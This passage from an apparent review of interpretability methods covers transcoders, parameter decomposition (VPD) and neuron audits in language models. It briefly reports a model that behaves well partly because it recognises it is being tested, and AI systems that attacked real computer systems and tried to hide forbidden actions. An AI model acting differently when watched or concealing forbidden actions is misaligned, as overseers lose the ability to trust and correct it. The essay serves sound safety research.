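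The paper's other test compares each substitute directly with what it replaces. For a transcoder, it measures how far any entry of the output can differ from the MLP layer's output when the input varies within a given region. Ladner and Althoff built the region from the activations that reworded sentences produced. They searched for bad cases to get a lower bound on the largest difference, and used a formal proof to get an upper bound. In GPT-2, this difference was substantial at every layer and grew in later layers, where they doubt that the features still allow meaningful interpretation. Transcoders generally did worse than SAEs, which have the easier job of copying their input.

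The lower limit rose along with the upper one, so the poor results in later layers are not just a weakness of the proof method. But the regions contain points between real activations, and some of these may never occur when the model processes text. The proofs also treat each layer separately, because the method can't yet track a region of inputs through a whole model.

Ladner and Althoff improved one substitute by retraining an SAE for GPT-2's sixth layer with a loss that penalised errors across the whole region. The proven upper limit on its error fell by about 90%, and it used only 13.9 active features on average, 81% fewer than before. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay in the list under rewording. The paper therefore shows that several widely available substitutes can diverge from their models on slightly different inputs, partly because of ordinary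 training, but it doesn't show that a faithful substitute is impossible.

### Two teams change priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of such work, their own and other people's. They also thought most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, which often involves large models, long written reasoning and tool use. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough for researchers to study safety problems in them directly.

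Their reasons include specific doubts about learned features. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to improve the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and felt they had learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tests. Classifiers built on a few SAE features were expected to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly did not. The team also got poor results when they used SAEs to try to remove knowledge from models. But SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it knows facts about a person.

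Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features worked no better.

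The Google DeepMind team also listed obstacles to full reverse engineering, including superposition across layers, reconstruction errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers ablate one part. The team did not call the goal impossible. It described ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and thought that most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere. Failing to beat a simple direction on a safety task is a good reason for a safety team to change its methods, but it is weak evidence about whether someone could eventually explain an MLP layer.

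A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking for benefits within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team wrote that it had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying how models think at other levels of description.

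Lindsey says the team faces new demands. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss warning signs. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. These demands would be urgent even if researchers could fully explain the MLP layers in ten years.

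Learned features remain in wide use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included work from the company's fellowship programme on a new kind of SAE. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap wrote that most current interpretability tools build on methods such as SAEs and transcoders, and that few build on neurons.

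## Decomposing the weights themselves

A transcoder has its own weights, so even a perfect description of its features does not explain which of the MLP layer's weights carry out the computation. That makes it hard to predict what an edit to the layer would change, or how the layer will behave on unfamiliar text. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into a sum of simple parts, and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026. Goodfire, where Cammarata also works, led the project.

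Bushnaq had earlier given another reason to start from the weights. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of the residual stream, whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then one combination of these attributes. A circuit that looks up facts about elephants reads the elephant direction, while another circuit in the same layer may read only size. A dictionary of activations has to describe an elephant's vector either as an animal or as 50 attributes, because including both would count everything twice. If the dictionary uses animals, the circuit that reads size has 1,000 small connections. Decomposing the weights could reveal both the elephant direction and the size direction, since a circuit reads each of them. A commenter objected that the real features in this example are the attributes, and that the animals are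 just combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that circuits for particular animals would still be very hard to recognise in a graph made only of attributes.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each product u vᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input with v and outputs u scaled by the result, so it resembles a neuron without the nonlinear function. The remainder Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the parts, and training pushes it towards zero. The number of parts C can exceed the number of rows and columns because the network may implement more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

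A two-by-two matrix can show what counts as a good split. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Suppose its input is (1, 1) on French text, (1, −1) on computer code and (2, 0) on code with French comments. Part A has the read vector (1, 1) and the write vector (1.5, 1.5). Part B has the read vector (1, −1) and the write vector (0.5, −0.5). A and B add up to W.

| Text | Input | Output of W | Part A | Part B | Part C |
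|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Code | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Code with French comments | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | (4, 2) |

French text needs only A and code needs only B, although all four weights in W contribute to both outputs. Text that mixes French and code needs both A and B.

Part C, with the read vector (1, 0) and the write vector (2, 1), gives the right output on mixed text by itself, so it would reduce the number of parts needed there from two to one. But the network has no separate mechanism for mixed text, so C is an invention, like the transcoder feature that memorised a common input pattern. To rule out such inventions, VPD requires the output to stay the same no matter which of the supposedly unneeded parts are left in. C fails this requirement because Δ now has to equal −C, and removing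 Δ while keeping A and B alongside C doubles the output on mixed text to (8, 4).

### Removing parts in the most damaging combination

VPD trains a second network, the causal importance function, to work out which parts matter at each token. This network takes in the original model's activations and gives every part a number g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means the part must stay, and 0 means removing any amount of it should be harmless. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a mask, which can take any value from g to 1, and compares the output with the original model's. A part with g = 0.3 can therefore lose up to 70% of its strength.

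Removing all the unneeded parts together would be too easy a test. If one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD counts both as needed. There are too many combinations to try, so VPD samples some masks at random and uses another optimiser, the adversary, to search for masks that do the most damage.

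An adversary with complete freedom to choose masks would make even good decompositions fail. Suppose 10,000 idle parts each contribute noise of 0.001 or −0.001. The total is typically about 0.1, but an adversary that kept only the positive contributions could raise it to about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks on a whole batch of text during evaluation, so it has to find systematic faults.

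The training loss adds up the errors under random and adversarial masks, a penalty on the size of Δ, and two penalties on importance. One penalises every nonzero g, which keeps the number of needed parts low. The other multiplies each part's total use by roughly the logarithm of that use. The team added it after finding parts that did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the dot product was strongly positive or strongly negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. For example, a part needed on 512 tokens gets a penalty of 512 × log₂ 513, or about 4,600. Two parts needed on 256 tokens each get a combined penalty of about 4,100, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty.

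### Earlier versions and toy models

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It already aimed for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any input. But each component contained as many numbers as the model has weights, so 100 components took 100 times the model's memory. The method used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input. Goodfire describes it as too computationally demanding to scale and too sensitive to its settings.

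*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to rank-one parts, a learned importance function and random ablations. Its method could handle slightly larger models, and the paper reports that it recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately than the earlier method, without that method's tendency to shrink the weights. Some toy models tested with this family of methods have mechanisms that act on features in superposition. Other researchers used the stochastic version to find induction heads in a small transformer.

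A toy model of compressed computation, which has more inputs than neurons, also exposed a possible weakness in Stochastic Parameter Decomposition. A commenter on the paper pointed out that the method separated the 100 inputs in one matrix but left the MLP computation as a single linear map. The commenter argued that this was inevitable because the method works on one matrix at a time.

On language models, random ablations missed the worst cases. Without adversarial training, Bushnaq and colleagues could find masks that removed only supposedly unneeded parts but made the output worse than random guessing. They developed VPD in response.

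### Results on a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers, a 768-entry residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. They decomposed 28 million of its 67 million parameters, leaving out the token embeddings. VPD had 38,912 parts available and ended with 9,972 live ones, meaning parts whose average importance was above one in a million. A typical token needed 205 of the live parts, or about 2%.

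| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the roughly 205 needed parts therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with inserting an SAE with 16 million features at a single layer of GPT-4, which reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. VPD decomposed every layer at once, but the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

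The decomposition held up less well against a determined adversary. The team measured the damage as the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions match. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal. The team does not want complete robustness, for the reason shown in the noise example, but thinks much more robustness is achievable.

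To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the loss less than ordinary transcoders did with the same number of active units. The comparison was not quite fair, because VPD is trained on the model's final output and ordinary transcoders are trained on the output of each layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output, the best ones raised the loss by only about 0.2, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

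However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on clean inputs from the original model raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs included the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. This is good evidence that VPD stays closer to what the layers compute.

VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a part was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The scores were competitive only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, on the grounds that these hardly affect the loss.

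VPD differs more clearly from transcoders on feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count of live parts), while transcoders used nearly all their available features. In a comparison of write directions, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's parts.

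But a part with no match also counts as unsplit. Across runs from different random starting points, the best match for a VPD write vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48, just below the 0.5 that counted as a match in the splitting test. For ordinary transcoders with a separate dictionary at each layer, the average was 0.81. VPD therefore finds a stable number of parts, but the parts themselves differ between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case there would be no single correct list of parts.

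### What VPD found in the MLP matrices

The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the 9,972 live parts in all its attention and MLP matrices. The contrast is sharpest in the second layer, where the MLP has 3,072 neurons but its two matrices have only 462 live parts. The other 386 of that layer's 848 live parts belong to attention.

Linsefors uses this low count as evidence against superposition among neurons. VPD could not have found more parts than neurons in any W_in matrix, because it had exactly 3,072 parts available for each one. This limit probably made little difference, since VPD left most of its capacity unused and found no more parts when it had four times as many available.

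The number of parts may not equal the number of things a layer computes. In the all-pairs scheme described earlier, W_in needs only one part for each input feature, so 2,000 parts could supply almost two million ANDs. The extra computations would have to appear as parts of W_out, and the method may not be able to separate them. A commenter on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* believed that the earlier version could not split a matrix into more parts than the length of its longer side. VPD's formula allows more, but a test on a trained layer known to compute in superposition would be stronger evidence.

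The count of live parts also excludes any part that the model needs on fewer than one token in a million, yet rare facts are the features that a network could most safely pack together. The needed parts perform only as well as a model 12% of the way through its training, so the missing performance may depend on mechanisms that VPD did not separate.

Even if the weights do consist of only a few parts, that would not make the neurons interpretable. A single part of W_in can write to hundreds of neurons, each of which can receive input from many other parts. Researchers needed a Fourier transform to understand the neurons in the modular addition network, even though it had few important directions.

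Some MLP parts have clear and important roles. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues found one part in the third layer's W_out and one in the fourth's that promote this bracket. Removing only the first part cut the probability to 0.158, removing only the second cut it to 0.243, and removing both cut it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favoured other closing symbols, so these parts seem to help it choose the right kind of bracket.

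The same example shows why the adversary matters. The researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found a circuit of 14. That circuit failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other parts to leave in. The circuit that passed the adversarial test was much larger and included many attention parts that carry information about the opening bracket.

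### Editing the emoticon parts

If a part has only one function, changing its write vector should change that function and little else. In the third MLP layer's W_out, Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. When they replaced the write vector of one of these parts with a vector that strongly promotes the token "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

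They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small update to a matrix. A LoRA update trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. One trained on ten examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit, but disturbed other text more. The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, although finding the part required decomposing the whole model.

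The team acknowledges that it picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them. The edit shows that at least one read vector in an MLP matrix picks out a meaningful context, but not how many others do. In another encouraging example, *Fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results when training changed only the one part whose label mentioned German and nothing else.

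### The nonlinearity between the matrices

VPD splits W_in and W_out, but the neurons' nonlinear function f still sits between them. The bracket circuit shows which parts influence which others, but not the formula that turns one part's activation into the next part's. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they have not yet explained the network's computation in this sense.

In the worst case, every part of W_in would interact with every other part inside the neurons. The team expects fewer interactions, because unrelated circuits would corrupt each other if they shared neurons while both were active, and training should prevent that. For example, a circuit that recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in should not interfere with one that does arithmetic with months. To check this, the team measured how much pairs of parts write to the same neurons on the same tokens. In the first MLP layer, many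 of the strong interactions were between closely related parts or involved a few parts that interact with almost every other part.

This supports the hope that researchers could explain an MLP layer in small blocks. But the measure is crude, because it does not test whether an interaction changes the model's output. Two parts can also overlap heavily where f is nearly linear, so their effects roughly add.

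### Cost and the importance function

VPD takes a lot of compute for such a small model. Its importance function is an eight-layer transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times the number it helps to explain. Training this function and the parts took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the original model. Several settings also need extensive tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless consider the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

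The importance function is also a gap in the explanation. It receives activations from every layer, and from later tokens that the original model cannot use when it processes a word. Nobody has reverse engineered how it computes a part's importance. The team thinks a better design would help, perhaps one that ranks parts by importance instead of sorting them largely into needed and unneeded.

A reader of the announcement raised a different concern, that VPD relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while circuits for a dangerous behaviour such as sustained deception might be active almost all the time. A co-author replied that VPD had found two attention parts, used on nearly every token, that direct attention to recent words. But the co-author conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were always active.

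### Larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. The table shows how VPD and a rival method they propose scored on the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20.

| Matrix | VPD | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, W_in of the first MLP layer | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, W_out of a middle MLP layer | 0.20 | 0.62 |
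| Qwen3-8B, attention output | 0.22 | 0.57 |

VPD's parts were no better than chance on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Ignoring weak importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, did not fix this. When Cao and colleagues edited the models by removing the VPD parts that most affected a chosen feature, the effect was no more specific to that feature than when they removed random parts.

These results count against the claim that VPD is ready to scale, but they come from researchers with a competing method and from a different setup. Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens and decomposed single matrices, whereas the original study used over six times as many tokens and decomposed all the matrices together. If the VPD team ran and tuned the method on a larger model, that would better test how well it scales.

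The rival method combines an SAE with a parameter decomposition. Each SAE feature switches one rank-one part of a weight matrix on or off, and the active parts are trained to reproduce the matrix's output directly, without using an error signal from the end of the model. In GPT-2's MLP layers, this produced some interpretable steps. For example, one part of a W_in matrix responds to news organisations such as NBC and Fox, and feeds most strongly into a part of W_out that is active in news contexts more generally.

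Cao and colleagues got these results after dropping VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and survive removal in any combination. They found that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. But the scores measure readability and local control, while the requirements are meant to rule out inventions like part C. Without these requirements, their method is close to a transcoder, which they describe as a special case of their framework, and it needs the same faithfulness checks as a transcoder.

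## Audits of individual neurons in large language models

A neuron is already part of the model, so researchers don't have to check that it matches the model, as they do with the transcoders and rank-one parts they build. The remaining risk is that people describe the neuron wrongly or too vaguely. Cammarata gives two figures for language models, 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023 and about 90% of neuron poles with one main function in 2026, but they come from very different ways of judging neurons.

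### How OpenAI scored its descriptions

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Then, given only that description and some other passages, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

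Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. This measure mixed random passages with ones that activated the neuron strongly, and it required a correlation above 0.7 between the guesses and the activations. At a correlation of 0.7, the guesses account for about half of the variance in the activations.

Scoring descriptions by correlation can favor one that misses most of the tokens on which a neuron fires over one that identifies them all. Suppose a neuron's activations on six tokens are 10, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Using one description, GPT-4 guesses 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0. This identifies every token on which the neuron fires, but the description scores only 0.55. Using another, GPT-4 guesses 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. This misses two of the three tokens, yet the description scores 0.99.

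The score therefore depends mostly on the strongest activations. A neuron with a clear meaning can fail because a one-line description isn't enough to predict how strongly it activates, and a neuron can pass even if it also responds weakly to something else. So 1.7% is a low estimate of the share of neurons with a recognisable theme, and it is weak evidence of how many have only one.

### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

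Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, so that remainder would be about 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

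The share of poles with one job is higher than the share of neurons with one job would be. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one job, 81% of neurons would have one job at both poles. Many of those neurons would still do different things at each pole.

The figure also depends on how far down the range of activations an auditor looks. One neuron in the essay responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people related to him. An auditor can set the cut-off as a percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's highest activation, and the two rules can select very different passages. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and its activation exceeds 1 on one token in 100 and 5 on one token in 10,000. Taking the top 1% of tokens includes activations barely above 1, while taking only activations above half the maximum excludes 99% of those tokens.

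Cammarata is wary of any single rule and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range of activations. He added an overall number because early reviewers of the essay wanted a reference point. Looking only at strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of the poles in the small sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that each pole has one main job, since a pole with four related jobs would also qualify.

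Cammarata attributes the offshoots to recursive generalisation, which he also sees in image models. In one language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The first step follows spelling but the second follows meaning, so "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". The idea appeared in a little-noticed part of a 2021 article he worked on, before he had watched neurons grow during training.

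Researchers could test this account without relying on anyone's judgment of what counts as related. Superposition works best when two uses of a neuron seldom fall on the same token, but it otherwise doesn't matter whether they appear in the same document. If neurons gain new uses that are related to their existing ones, those uses should appear in the same documents far more often than chance.

*NeuronScope* splits each neuron's strong activations into groups and describes each group separately. It found about five distinct concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Even after the descriptions were revised several times, the activations predicted from them had average correlations of only 0.39 to 0.66 with the true activations.

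The conflict with the 90% figure may come partly from different ways of counting concepts. *NeuronScope* starts with a deliberately broad list of what might activate the neuron, splits it into the simplest possible conditions, and merges those that an embedding model places close together. It could easily count "diy" and "do it yourself" as two concepts where Cammarata sees one job with an offshoot. But offshoots seem unlikely to fully explain a count of five concepts, and nobody has yet applied both counting rules to the same neurons.

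### Ablating weak activations

Tigges and colleagues published the technical companion to the essay in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer of such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token.

At each token, inneratom-ai kept the 320 most strongly activated of the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons in every layer. Setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

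Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on the model's capabilities as modest, but it could be larger than it sounds when measured in training compute. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.2, which is 0.5 above the lowest possible value. A 2.9% rise in loss would widen that gap by 0.064. If the gap shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, as in the earlier sparse autoencoder example, the ablated model performs like one trained with about 45% of the compute. That is much better than the 7% in the autoencoder example, though both figures assume hypothetical losses.

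The ablation also left on all the neurons in each layer's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router picks. When inneratom-ai counted these neurons as well, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to stay within the same 2.9% to 12%.

Sparse activity makes the remaining neurons easier to describe because an explanation can leave out weak activations, but it does not reveal what those neurons mean. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence on later parts of the model when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description that is accurate for those 6% of activations would therefore cover most of what the neuron does.

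### Grouping a neuron's jobs into modes

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, then clustering these subcircuits into groups they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which may have arisen because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

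Sorting by circuit can give fewer groups than sorting by topic, because two passages on unrelated subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. This seems the right choice for reverse engineering, which aims to explain the computation, but it means that a neuron with one mode does not necessarily represent one concept.

With a loose enough merging threshold, clustering will also return a small number of groups for almost anything. Tigges and colleagues therefore include baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. A random direction mixes the activity of many neurons, so a strict method should split it into many modes, none of them dominant. The difference between neurons and random directions is better evidence than the number of modes, because the same threshold applies to both and so a loose one can't explain the difference.

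### Predicting, simulating and triggering neurons

Tigges and colleagues used research agents (language models that run their own experiments) to write a description of each neuron. They then gave the descriptions to a judge model and tested them in three ways.

The judge first had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text. Random text is unlikely to mention Colorado or anything like it, so a broader description such as "places in the western United States" might do equally well. Passages about Utah, or about Colorado in contexts where the neuron does not fire, would be a much harder test.

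The 95% accuracy would also be less informative in ordinary use, where most neurons seldom fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 but wrongly flags about 5,000 others, so the neuron fires on fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

The simulation test is more demanding. The judge guessed the neuron's activation on each token in the strongly active range, and the team measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these guesses could repair. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could repair. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation would undo 0.08 of this, the guesses would undo about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage.

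Unlike OpenAI's correlation, this measure gives more weight to the activations that matter to the model's output. But it still tests one neuron at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact. If researchers replaced the activations of thousands of neurons with guesses at once, the errors could build up over the layers, as they do when researchers replace several MLP layers with transcoders.

In the last test, the judge used the description to write text that would activate the neuron. It produced passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be very hard to do with a wrong description. But if a neuron has three unrelated uses, a description can pass by identifying only one of them, so the test can't show that a description is complete.

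Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions that a short description can capture. The simulation results support this well for strong activations. Weak activations remain harder to describe, and ablating them in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%.

### What neurons add to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap started with what a neuron contributes to the output and treated what makes it fire as a separate question, since a neuron that responds to many unrelated inputs can still have a single effect. Shone did this work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

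A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can miss the neuron's effect on the output. For example, one neuron promotes "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel, but an automated description of when it activates does not mention "John". The neuron's gate opens only when its other read vector has a negative dot product with the input, so its activation is negative and the layer subtracts the write vector. "John" therefore lies in the direction opposite to the write vector, and someone who read the vector with its stored sign would see the tokens that the neuron suppresses.

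A neuron's write vector could still combine two unrelated concepts, and the neuron would then add both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with a tool called the J-lens and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even at this low rate, a model that uses 100,000 neurons on a token would have up to 1,000 mixed contributions. The result also depends on the J-lens, which would miss a second meaning that it cannot express.

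Another objection to reading neurons is that representations seem to change from layer to layer, as several earlier studies found. If each layer used its own coordinates, the same write vector could mean "John" at layer 10 and something else at layer 20, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for every layer.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would make the connections between neurons easier to trace, since the vector one neuron writes would still mean roughly the same thing when a neuron several layers later reads it. The experiment does not show what the later neuron does with that vector.

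In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as ready-made tools for detecting harmful text and steering models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their write vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

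Comparing the same neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to find evidence that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested conceal hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. These results meet the practical standard of success with descriptions that need no extra training, but they don't show how much of the layer's computation the chosen neurons explain.

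### Reading a neuron from its weights

Most of these audits start from passages of text, so they can miss whatever the passages do not contain. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the weights instead. Its method, ROTATE, multiplies one of a neuron's vectors by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. If the vector has one clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to the average.

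Kurtosis measures this. For scores z_i with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of

((z_i − μ)/σ)⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens in 100 share one high score and the rest score zero, the kurtosis is about 8. If only one token in 100 has the high score, the kurtosis is about 98.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether kurtosis tracks meaning, using neurons that another team had found to encode a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

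Most neurons have lower kurtosis, perhaps because their vectors mix several concepts. ROTATE tries to separate these by turning the neuron's vector w into a nearby vector v with sharper token scores. It minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where z holds the token scores of v. The first part of the loss rewards high kurtosis. The second keeps v close to w, since otherwise the search could wander off to any direction with a clear meaning. When it has found one vector, the method hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again. Fifty rounds give a set of vectors, which the researchers call vocabulary channels, that together rebuild w almost exactly in direction.

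Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels for 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the texts that fitted. In a separate test, a judge saw a passage that strongly activated the neuron and chose which of five descriptions best explained it. One description was of the channel that best matched the passage, and the other four came from other neurons.

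| Test | ROTATE channels | Features from SAEs | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires more on texts that fit | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Judge picks the right description | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better than the autoencoders in every layer, although the comparison favours it somewhat because the autoencoders were trained to describe the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. In both Gemma layers, more than half of the channels failed the first test. ROTATE therefore finds real structure in the weights, but many of its channels don't describe what activates the neuron.

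Ablating channels gave cleaner results. When the researchers removed the channel that best matched a passage, the neuron's activation on that passage dropped close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. The drop was expected, because they matched passages to channels by the same dot product that the ablation reduces. But the small effect of removing other channels was not guaranteed, and it suggests that each channel controls its own share of the neuron's activity.

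The researchers also combined channels into descriptions of whole neurons, then compared these with descriptions based on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. On passages ranked between 100th and 500th by activation strength, a judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions to those of a leading automated pipeline in 63–69% of comparisons. ROTATE had a much smaller advantage on the top-ranked passages, where a simpler method that also used token scores nearly tied with it. A description based only on peak activations therefore misses some of what a neuron does at moderate activation.

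The method runs 50 rounds on every neuron, so its results don't show that each neuron has 50 meanings. Some channels may also be variants of the same idea. Token scores suit some neurons better than others, because a neuron whose output matters only to later layers may promote no recognisable set of words. For the main experiments, Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers whose weights align well with the vocabulary.

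### Larger models need more neurons per token

Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a model might use too many at once for anyone to follow. The 23 models that inneratom-ai tested included 17 dense ones from four families. In each family, larger models needed more neurons per token to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss, though these made up a smaller share of the model's neurons.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
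|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

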